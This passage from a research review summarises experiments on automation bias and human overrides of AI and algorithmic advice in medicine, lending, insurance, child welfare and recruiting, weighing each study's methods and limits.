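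The intensive-care doctors in Nagendran's experiment showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. They rated their likelihood of using an AI system for sepsis prescriptions at about 2.2 to 2.6 out of 5 on average, although AI advice had just changed their doses. Doctors who found the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice. A hospital therefore can't use a staff survey about trust to find out who will follow a wrong recommendation.

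### Wrong diagnoses

Errors are easier to plant in diagnosis, where experts can usually agree on a right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

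Half of the physicians received the model's original recommendations. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from marked the answers. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than these averages. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, the unadjusted gap on the altered ones was about 23 points. The physicians were free to ignore the model, so forced use can't explain the result.

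However, the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the gap combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of help from right ones. The trial does not show whether physicians given the altered advice did worse than they would have done without advice. It also does not show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, found even larger differences among 27 radiologists. They graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it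 was wrong. Here too, the comparison is between correct and wrong advice, so part of the gap comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

A smaller experiment in Sánchez's review did include an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For the cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. These additional misses are errors of omission, and they fit Alberdi and colleagues' suggestion that readers search unmarked areas less thoroughly. Ten readers are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers chose an unusually high share of cases in which the AI made mistakes.

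*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) also compared wrong advice with no advice, in a much larger sample of 457 hospital clinicians. They judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from a standard model raised this by about three percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

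Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had led to the model's answer. These images could have revealed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, but clinicians who saw them still did about nine points worse than without any advice. Clinicians who saw the biased model's advice without the images did slightly worse still, but that difference could have been due to chance.

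### Whether a colleague would mislead them too

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to treating results like Qazi's as evidence of automation bias, because wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. On this view, a physician who accepts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis might just as easily have accepted it from a colleague.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as a model's output for some and as a senior colleague's for others. A control group would get no advice. If the model label led to more mistakes than the colleague label, the difference would be specific to machines. If both labels led to equally many mistakes, and to more than in the control group, the problem would be advice in general.

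Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, which supports the objection. But the experiment changed only the label, so it can't measure how other differences between a program and a colleague affect a physician's vigilance. A program can produce a suggestion for every patient within seconds, while a colleague rarely checks every prescription. A program may also be right hundreds of times in a row before it makes a mistake.

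The radiologists in Dratsch's study also had some reason to follow the wrong suggestions, because they had just seen ten correct ones in a row. They relied on the suggestions too much if they gave them more weight than this record justified, but their error rate alone doesn't show how much weight was justified.

The dispute is partly about how to define automation bias. If it means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves, a physician can show it even if she would overrate a colleague's advice just as much. If it means trusting machines more than people, these experiments provide little evidence of it. The right remedy for a hospital depends on which problem its physicians have. Warnings about AI may help those who trust machines more than people, but those who accept any advice too readily need a habit of checking all advice.

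### The effect of experience

Experience protected people reading medical images from wrong advice, though not completely in every study. The table combines Dratsch's mammogram results with those of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries). The brain-scan columns cover only cases in which the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there.

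| Reader's experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right advice | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans judged normal, no AI | Brain scans judged normal, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| **Moderate** | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| **High** | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

On the mammograms, the three groups did equally well when the advice was right. A hospital that assessed its radiologists while they used a reliable tool might see no difference between a beginner and an expert until the tool failed. The brain-scan figures come from 30 readings per experience level, so the very experienced readers' apparent resistance to wrong advice could be luck.

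Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a more extreme difference. They tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's records and suggests whether the child has it. When the suggestion was wrong, trainee clinicians were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But the study adds very little to the evidence from radiology, because it had only 21 participants and the published percentages imply just ten decisions with wrong advice, four of them by trainees.

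Experience made less difference in intensive care. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between a doctor's years of experience and how closely they followed the AI's suggested dose. In the simulated ward, senior physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior physicians stopped 79%, a gap that could be due to chance.

One likely reason for the difference is that an experienced radiologist can check a suggestion against the image. An intensive-care doctor cannot check a fluid dose this way, because even experts disagree about the right amount. If so, experience protects clinicians from wrong advice mainly when it gives them a way to test that advice.

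Junior physicians in the simulation also made up for their inexperience by requesting a senior opinion, which they did in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. With these requests included, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Requesting an opinion depends on a senior colleague being available, and a junior doctor on a night shift may not have one.

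### Clinicians who rely too little, and gains from good advice

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but in both cases they mostly trusted their own judgement. This protected them from the AI's mistakes and also limited what they gained from its correct answers.

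Specialists doing a familiar task have good reason to trust their own judgement, but general practitioners judging skin problems seem to have less. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice on a dermatology problem.

Good advice can also improve decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the male patient and from 63% to 80% for the female patient.

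Much of the gain came from the question of where to send the patient. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the recommended answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Most preferred an urgent stress test within two or three days. Physicians who accept a correction on this kind of question are using the model as its designers intended.

Goh and colleagues randomised the patient's race and sex but gave every physician the AI's advice. Some physicians might have corrected their answers if simply asked to think again. No group was asked to do so without the advice, so the size of the AI's contribution is uncertain. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, while the physicians had to find it themselves. The experiment shows that physicians will accept good advice, but it covered only one case and so can't measure how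 often they recognise it.

When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, its advice had changed, and it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. The newer version could have misled a physician who had learned to trust ChatGPT on chest pain in 2023.

Other experiments also found gains, especially when the advice was good. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. They changed only 9.7% of their grades, but the share of suspicious cases they identified rose from 72% to 82%, measured against expert opinion rather than confirmed cancers. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 94 radiographers and students a model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray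 examinations. Its feedback still improved accuracy, except when the feedback was wrong or when students read images showing injury or disease.

In their 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

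The meta-analysis's result is consistent with the clinical experiments. In Jacobs's experiment, the model performed better than the clinicians, but using it did not improve their performance overall. However, the meta-analysis averages very different tasks, which can hide cases where people use AI well. Most of the experiments also used models that are now several years old.

### How far the results apply to practice

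In most of these experiments, between about a quarter and just over half of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The averages over all cases are therefore a poor guide to how clinicians would do with a good system. If 95% of the recommendations in Jacobs's experiment had been right, and the clinicians had responded to right and wrong ones as they did in the experiment, they would have scored about 0.38, slightly better than without advice.

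Frequent mistakes may also have kept the clinicians more alert than they would be in practice, but only if the clinicians noticed the mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not easily learn how often a particular model erred. Choudhury's participants learned of every mistake immediately and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. In practice, a clinician may not find out that a recommendation was wrong for weeks, if ever.

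No patient was at risk in any of these experiments, which may have made clinicians less careful than they would be at work. In the radiotherapy study described earlier, physicians chose the model's plans less often when treating real patients. On the other hand, clinicians have less time at work. Among Choudhury's participants, those with 45 seconds per case and those with no time limit both accepted about half of the wrong advice. The two groups saw different cases, so this is only weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference.

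Most participants also used the software for little more than an hour, and many for less. The tool was unfamiliar to them, and they had often been warned that it could be wrong. So these experiments can't show whether clinicians check a tool less after years of daily use.

In many of the experiments the researchers wrote the wrong advice themselves, so the age of the models matters less than it seems. It matters more whether the errors they wrote resemble those that current systems make. Extreme doses of a vasopressor are easy to catch. A newer language model may make fewer mistakes, but the rest could be harder to spot, such as a plausible diagnosis with a well-written argument that leaves out one test result. If clinicians catch fewer errors of this kind, the 83% from the simulated ward is too high for the tools that hospitals are now adopting.

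## Field experiments on what underwriters' overrides are worth

The best field evidence on underwriters comes from lending. Researchers can plant errors to measure how often people catch a model's mistakes, but the value of an override depends on what happens to the customer afterwards. Lenders learn this within months or a few years, when borrowers repay or default.

### What carries over from lending to insurance

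Loan and insurance underwriters do similar work. Both read a file alongside a risk score, set a price and terms, and work within authority limits, such as a car lender's restrictions on loans worth much more than the car. Both can also pick up soft information. Evidence on how lenders' staff use scores, limits and conversations is therefore relevant to insurers.

Insurers would learn much more slowly than the lender in the car-loan experiment described below which overrides were right. Almost a quarter of the borrowers in that experiment defaulted, so the lender could compare thousands of good and bad outcomes. Few healthy people in their thirties die in the first years of a policy, and some liability claims against businesses arrive long after the policy has ended. One bad override can also wipe out an insurer's profit from many good ones, because a claim may be hundreds of times the premium,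 whereas a lender can lose little more than the loan.

Another difference is adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are a bad risk to be keener to buy cover. Borrowers conceal problems too, but someone with worrying symptoms has a reason to buy a larger life-insurance policy, and to buy it from whichever insurer asks the fewest questions. An underwriter's habits can therefore change who applies next, which a comparison of individual policies would not show.

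In commercial insurance, underwriters also deal with customers through a broker. The broker chooses what to put in the submission and can take other clients elsewhere if an underwriter keeps declining the broker's submissions. An underwriter may accept a poor risk to keep a good broker, and we can't judge whether that was worthwhile from the result of that one policy.

### Underwriters against a machine in car lending

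At the end of 2012, a US company that buys car loans from dealers introduced an automated underwriting system. The company randomly assigned half of its applications to the system and half to its human underwriters. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), an early draft of the study, describes how the lending process works. A customer chooses a car, and the dealer sends the credit application to several lenders, which each decide whether to bid for the loan and on what terms. The automated system did everything a human underwriter did, and neither the dealers nor the borrowers knew about the experiment.

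*Rise of the Machines*, the published version, reports that the automated process earned 10.2% higher profits on its loans than human underwriters did and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. The draft, which covers about 140,000 loans, reports the same percentages. In the draft, human underwriters' loans earned roughly $2,650 per $10,000 invested, and the machine's earned about $270 more. About 235 of every 1,000 loans underwritten by a person defaulted, compared with about 219 of every 1,000 underwritten by the machine.

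Some of the profit came from pricing. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, in a market where borrowers typically paid about 19%. The machine's loans also defaulted less often, even though higher rates usually go with riskier borrowers.

The people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The gap was widest on loans to borrowers with a below-average credit score, above-average debts and a past bankruptcy, where the machine's profit was 20.8% higher. This counts against the common argument that complicated applicants need a human underwriter. A complicated borrower isn't necessarily unusual, because a lender that specialises in people with poor credit often sees bankruptcies. A model therefore has plenty of them to learn from, while a person still has to weigh many facts at once.

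The underwriters also had a reason to make bad loans, because they earned commission and were bidding against three to ten other lenders. A low interest rate helped them win the loan even if it cost their employer money. The lender restricted lending to high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human-underwritten loans clustered right at that limit, which obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose. Among these loans, the machine's profit advantage rose to 24.7%, and human underwriters' borrowers were 40.2% more likely to default within three years. An insurer that relies on authority limits to control overrides could have the same problem just below each limit.

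The machine therefore outperformed underwriters whose decisions reflected both their judgement and their pay scheme. Paying them for loans that borrowers repaid might have narrowed the gap, but the lender didn't test this.

About half of the loans studied in the draft were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to forecast part of the profit. The machine's advantage was 9.5% among loans whose full term had passed, close to the overall figure, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the forecasts.

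Such a comparison can take two years to reveal a difference in default rates. The two groups had similar rates 12 and 18 months after the loans began, and the machine's advantage appeared only at 24 months. A lender that had stopped the experiment at 18 months would have concluded that the machine was no better at avoiding defaults.

### Suppliers who could adjust a machine's credit limit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to augmented intelligence in trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The company Credit2B gave suppliers a recommended credit limit for each customer and a score based on a neural network's estimate of whether the customer would pay on time.

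In November 2018, Costello and colleagues randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider that started at the recommended limit and could be moved towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Suppliers were told to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers still saw only the model's number. Most suppliers used Credit2B's report to document credit approvals, so the slider made it easier to depart from the model while still following company procedure.

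Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer large increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among their customers than in the comparison group, and fewer of their unpaid bills went to debt collectors.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others on listed companies or on private companies that used social media. Suppliers seem to have helped where the model had little information and they had dealt with the customer directly. In one comment from Credit2B's records, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go". Suppliers may be better than a model at judging such a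 promise.

Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made payment worse. Suppliers may have accepted this to win business, since total orders grew 68% more among those with the slider. But the order figures cover each supplier's whole business, so they don't show that the extra orders came from the customers who received more credit. An increase of that size within two months also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

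The study has other weaknesses. Credit2B didn't save the slider settings, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the credit suppliers gave. The researchers hadn't registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. This makes a chance finding more likely, although a separate machine-learning analysis was meant to guard against it. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Above all, the car-loan results are a reason for caution about two months of data, even though trade credit falls due much sooner than a car loan.

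### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The car-loan and slider experiments made different comparisons. The car lender compared a person working alone with a machine working alone. In the slider experiment, Costello and colleagues gave both groups the machine's recommendation and varied how easily people could depart from it. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though the first experiment appears to show that underwriters should leave decisions to the machine and the second that they should have more freedom to adjust its recommendations.

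Both results could hold at the same company, because an underwriter who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve on it by overriding it only where she has information the model lacks. The slider's instructions told underwriters to do this. The car lender's underwriters had to judge every application from scratch, including those where they had nothing to add.

The two groups also had different information. The suppliers sold to their customers regularly, whereas the car lender's underwriters saw an application from a stranger and sometimes heard a remark from the dealer. In this respect, a life-insurance underwriter is more like the car lender's underwriters, while a commercial underwriter who has renewed the same factory's policy for ten years is more like the suppliers.

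In both experiments, people offered easier terms when rivals wanted the same customer, and the quality of their lending fell. A lender earns only from the loan, so it can't recover the loss through sales as a supplier may.

Neither experiment measured what a person adds to a model that would otherwise decide alone. Even among the suppliers without the slider, some let their staff depart from the model's recommendation, with or without a senior manager's approval. Across both groups and the whole study period, the credit suppliers gave differed from the recommendation by an average of 62%. A full test would randomly assign applications to the model alone, the underwriter alone, or the underwriter with the model's advice.

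### A Chinese lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses in China's Zhejiang province. The company had tried all three arrangements, though one after another instead of at random. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a government cap on interest rates stopped the system from charging risky borrowers enough to cover their risk. The system rejected so many applications that it held back the company's growth, so the company hired new loan officers to make the final decisions.

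The AI system now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer makes the final decision after talking online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. In 2024, officers approved larger and longer loans at lower rates than the system proposed. The system had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans they approved, which is less surprising given that the company had hired them because the system refused too many applications.

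For about 18,500 loans, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The difference varied widely between loans. The officers did slightly better on 52% of them, but some large losses pulled their average profit below the AI's by about 0.5% of the loan amount.

Officers added the most value when they used soft information, which Chen and colleagues identified from the officers' written comments. For example, one officer noted that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the one suing. The table converts some of the published results into percentage points of the amount lent.

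| Circumstances of the loan | Change in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| **Borrower's family would support repayment** | +0.9 |
| **Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit** | +0.6 |
| **Officer wrote long comments** | +0.5 |
| **Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower** | +0.2 |
| **Half-hour before the staff dinner** | −0.4 |
| **Officer had little experience of the industry** | −0.7 |
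| **Officer was behind colleagues in loans approved** | −0.7 |
| **Officer and borrower came from the same hometown** | −1.1 |
| **Borrower had loans from other lenders** | −1.4 |

The effect of the half-hour before dinner disappeared when Chen and colleagues analysed all the factors together, so it is the least reliable row in the table. Borrowers with several loans are a more serious problem. As with the car loans, people did worst on the complicated cases, even though these officers could see the AI's recommendation.

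Pay and targets mattered here too. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who were behind their colleagues made changes that were less profitable. In July 2024, the company began to give the default rate on past loans the same weight as the number of approvals in assessing officers. After that, soft information added more profit and hometown ties did less damage, but complexity and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because officers were trying harder. The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so something else that happened in mid-2024 could explain these differences.

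The weakest part of the study is its estimate of what the AI would have earned. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a set of slides discussing the paper, Liu objects that the estimate assumes any borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose the AI proposes 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 160,000, and the borrower can't keep up with the larger payments. The officer's larger loan caused the default, but the estimate assumes the smaller one would have failed too.

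The estimate is even harder to interpret when the AI recommended refusing the loan. The system proposes terms even for applicants it rejects, and the calculation treats the company as having lent on those terms. In fact, following the AI would have avoided the whole loss if the borrower defaulted and earned nothing from that customer if the borrower repaid. The officers' true average could therefore be better or worse than −0.5%, and the study can't show whether overruling the AI's refusals was profitable. Its findings on when officers do better or worse are more useful, although they also depend on the estimate.

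### The selective-labels problem

Chen and colleagues had data only on loans that officers approved. A wrong approval eventually showed up as a default, but when an officer refused someone the AI would have accepted, nobody learned whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label".

Suppose an insurance underwriter declines 50 applicants whom the model would have accepted, and 45 of them would never have made a claim. The insurer has lost 45 good customers, but its records show only that the policies she approved have few claims. An underwriter who declines every slightly doubtful applicant will look excellent by this measure. She will also never get the feedback that might make her less strict, because she hears only about the mistakes where she was too generous.

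The problem also affects the model if the insurer trains the next version only on customers it accepted. That version learns nothing from the applicants the underwriter turned away, and may recommend rejecting similar people.

Liu points out that missing refusals could make soft information look more valuable than it is. Officers may approve a doubtful borrower only when they hear something reassuring, and refuse when they hear something worrying. The data then include only the conversations that led to loans, so nobody can check whether the worries behind the refusals were justified. Liu suggests that the company at least count the applications that the AI approved and officers refused. If these are under 5%, the concern is small, but at 20% to 30% the findings would need much stronger caveats.

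Random assignment solves part of the problem. The car lender sent similar applications to its underwriters and its machine, and the two made about the same number of loans. The lender could therefore compare the profit from each group of applications without knowing how refused applicants would have behaved, although it still couldn't tell which refusals were wrong.

To find out how refused applicants would have turned out, a lender could approve a small random sample of them and accept the losses. It could also assign files at random to strict and lenient underwriters and track the additional customers the lenient ones accept. The first method would be expensive for an insurer, because a single large claim could cost more than the whole experiment, and both would take many years for life insurance. Life insurers' existing post-issue audits don't help much because they cover only people who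 received a policy.

### Adjusted ratings at a commercial bank

Even approved loans may reveal little if almost everyone repays. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 ratings that a large US bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard, which adds up points for the borrower's characteristics, first rated each customer's risk from 1 to 15. A manager then reviewed the file and could change the rating, which bankers call notching. Because the data included only 359 defaults, Harding and Vasconcelos studied only what the managers changed, not whether they were right.

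The bank's managers often changed ratings, mostly towards higher risk, and moved some customers from 7 to 13. The car lender's underwriters and the Chinese loan officers tended towards easier terms. Incentives may explain the difference. The bank assessed its rating managers on how much risk they took and left the search for new business to other staff, while the car lender paid commission and the Chinese company counted approvals. Only a few firms show this pattern, and their customers differ in many ways, but it suggests that an insurer could use how it pays its underwriters to predict the direction of their overrides.

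Harding and Vasconcelos also trained algorithms that correctly predicted the managers' final ratings more than 95% of the time. The predictions were based mostly on the borrower's finances, and less on qualitative facts such as the quality of its management. If an algorithm can reproduce the managers' decisions from data the bank already holds, few of those decisions can depend on something only the manager knew. But someone still has to judge and record the quality of a firm's management. An algorithm that copies the managers also copies their mistakes, including any differences between managers that have nothing to do with the borrower.

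### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong scores in real work. The county's hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a model gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with the authorities. It marked the most serious cases as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated.

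The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, for instance by reading past events as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as, or close to, the ones the workers had seen.

Workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, investigating 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. These investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the underscored families who were investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

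These workers avoided many errors of omission, which is encouraging because such errors were common in the simulated prescribing and breast-screening experiments. But they had advantages that an underwriter may lack. They had heard the call or read its details, and could open the county records that the software was misreading. They had also all learned the job before the model arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

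"Wrong" here means that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, so this comparison wouldn't reveal cases where the model was mistaken even with the right inputs. Similarly, an underwriter who can look up an applicant's prescriptions might notice that the software has missed one, but could still struggle to tell whether the model gives that drug too much weight.

### How a human adviser changes what customers do

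A person's involvement can also affect the customer. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. They trained a model that predicted with 73% accuracy which borrowers would default. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, saw the model's risk rating, and gave a final recommendation.

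The advisers' final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time. Their recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few advisers and only 24 different loans, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The researchers then invited customers at two branches to invest money provided for the experiment in ten of the loans. Each customer made a first choice, received advice and made a final choice. The researchers randomly told each customer that the advice came from an AI, from an adviser working with an AI, or from an adviser alone. In fact, the last two groups received the same advice, which an adviser had prepared with the AI's help.

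Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew an adviser had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. When they thought the adviser had worked without AI, they followed it about as closely as when the two had worked together. In a further online experiment, people trusted advice from a human and an AI more than advice from the AI alone because the human's involvement reassured them. They didn't seem to expect the joint advice to be better.

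The AI's recommendations and the joint ones were each right for seven of the ten loans, so customers who followed the advice more closely tended to earn more. With a worse model, the same trust would have cost them money. An adviser who approves a model's suggestion without checking it can therefore do more harm than the model would alone, because the customer is more likely to act on it. The same could happen when a physician gives a patient the software's treatment recommendation without checking it.

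*Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar arrangement in insurance, though with sales agents rather than underwriters. About 800 agents at a private US exchange helped retirees choose health plans. In 2015, before the exchange built an AI tool into the agents' software, customers' plans cost them an average of $1,260 more than the cheapest suitable option. By 2017, when every agent saw the tool's ratings, choices had improved by about $278 per customer, and calls were about a fifth shorter.

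The tool estimated each customer's likely medical costs but didn't account for which doctors a plan covered, and the agents gave the choice of doctors as much weight as before. They seem to have followed the tool on costs and kept their own judgement on doctors, which is how complementarity should work. The exchange assigned customers to agents at random, but it gave the tool to all agents, so other changes between 2015 and 2017 may explain some of the improvement. All four researchers owned shares in Picwell, the company that made the tool.

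Gruber and colleagues found that, as choices improved, sicker customers became more likely to end up in generous plans and healthier ones in cheaper plans. If every agent used such a tool, adverse selection could get worse, at a cost to insurers.

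## How reliance and skill change over time

After using dosing software every day for a year, a physician might stop checking its suggestions because they are nearly always right. She might never notice that it has always been wrong about one group of patients. Or she might still check carefully but have become worse at working out a dose herself. Any of these would lead her to approve more wrong doses, but reminding her to pay attention would help only if she had stopped checking.

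Researchers have compared doctors' colonoscopies without AI before and after the doctors had used it for months. The experiments below on checking and on learning each lasted a single session, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens over longer periods.

### Whether people check less when the model is better

Recruiters, like underwriters, read a file alongside a model's recommendation and say yes or no. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for about an hour each to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at mathematics.

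He randomly assigned recruiters to use no AI or one of three AI tools, which were right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them how accurate their tool was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and only the remaining 32 counted. The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, with figures adjusted for differences between them.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
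|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seconds per application** | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| **Recommendations followed** | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| **Correct decisions** | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters whose tool was 85% accurate spent 11 seconds less on each application than those whose tool was 75% accurate, which fits the theory that people make less effort as a model improves. But recruiters with the better tool spent about as long as those who had no AI. The difference came mostly from the weaker tool slowing people down, perhaps because they knew it was often wrong.

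The better tool did not clearly lead to worse decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better on a second measure, which also accounted for their confidence, but that result was borderline.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose tool was 85% accurate could have matched that accuracy by accepting every recommendation. On that measure, they followed it too little. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its recommendations. The more experienced recruiters gained less from this tool, apparently because they trusted their own judgement more.

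Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. They described the better tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". He suspects that people reacted to these words, if they reacted to anything. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic that it would reproduce the difference in time.

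The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that recruiters adjust their effort to what they hear about a tool, but little evidence about whether they make less effort as they get used to it. The extra time recruiters spent with the weaker tool fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the scored task to about eight in the second. Their accuracy did not fall, so they may just have become more efficient. It is plausible that physicians and underwriters check less over months, but these results only suggest it.

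A hospital or insurer might try to detect such a decline from its override rate. Suppose underwriters override 10% of a model's suggestions in January and 4% in December. They may be checking less, they may have learned to stop rejecting good advice, or the insurer may have improved the model. At Penda's clinics, clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved as the months passed, but their managers had begun to coach them. To tell these explanations apart, an employer would have to compare how often people follow wrong advice early on with how often they follow it later.

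### Whether people learn that the model is wrong

Clinicians might correct for a model's faults over time if they saw how their patients fared. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented rare disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. They decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

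The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and patients had a 70% chance either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| **"High sensitivity" patients given the drug** | 89% | 78% |
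| **"Low sensitivity" patients given the drug** | 56% | 37% |
| **Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity"** | 70 | 68 |
| **Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity"** | 51 | 47 |
| **Correct rating for both groups** | 50 | 0 |

After seeing all 60 outcomes, physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, at an average of 3.65 out of 5. The second experiment didn't include this rating. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were not clearly more likely to follow its labels.

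In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices helped hide the error. They gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered. The treatment rates imply that about 65% of them did, compared with 48% of the "low sensitivity" patients. A physician who compared these recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare only the patients who received the drug.

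An underwriter's decisions could also make a wrong prediction appear correct. If a model wrongly rates people with migraine as high risk and the underwriter raises their premiums, the healthiest of them may buy cover elsewhere. Those who stay will then claim more often on average, as the model predicted.

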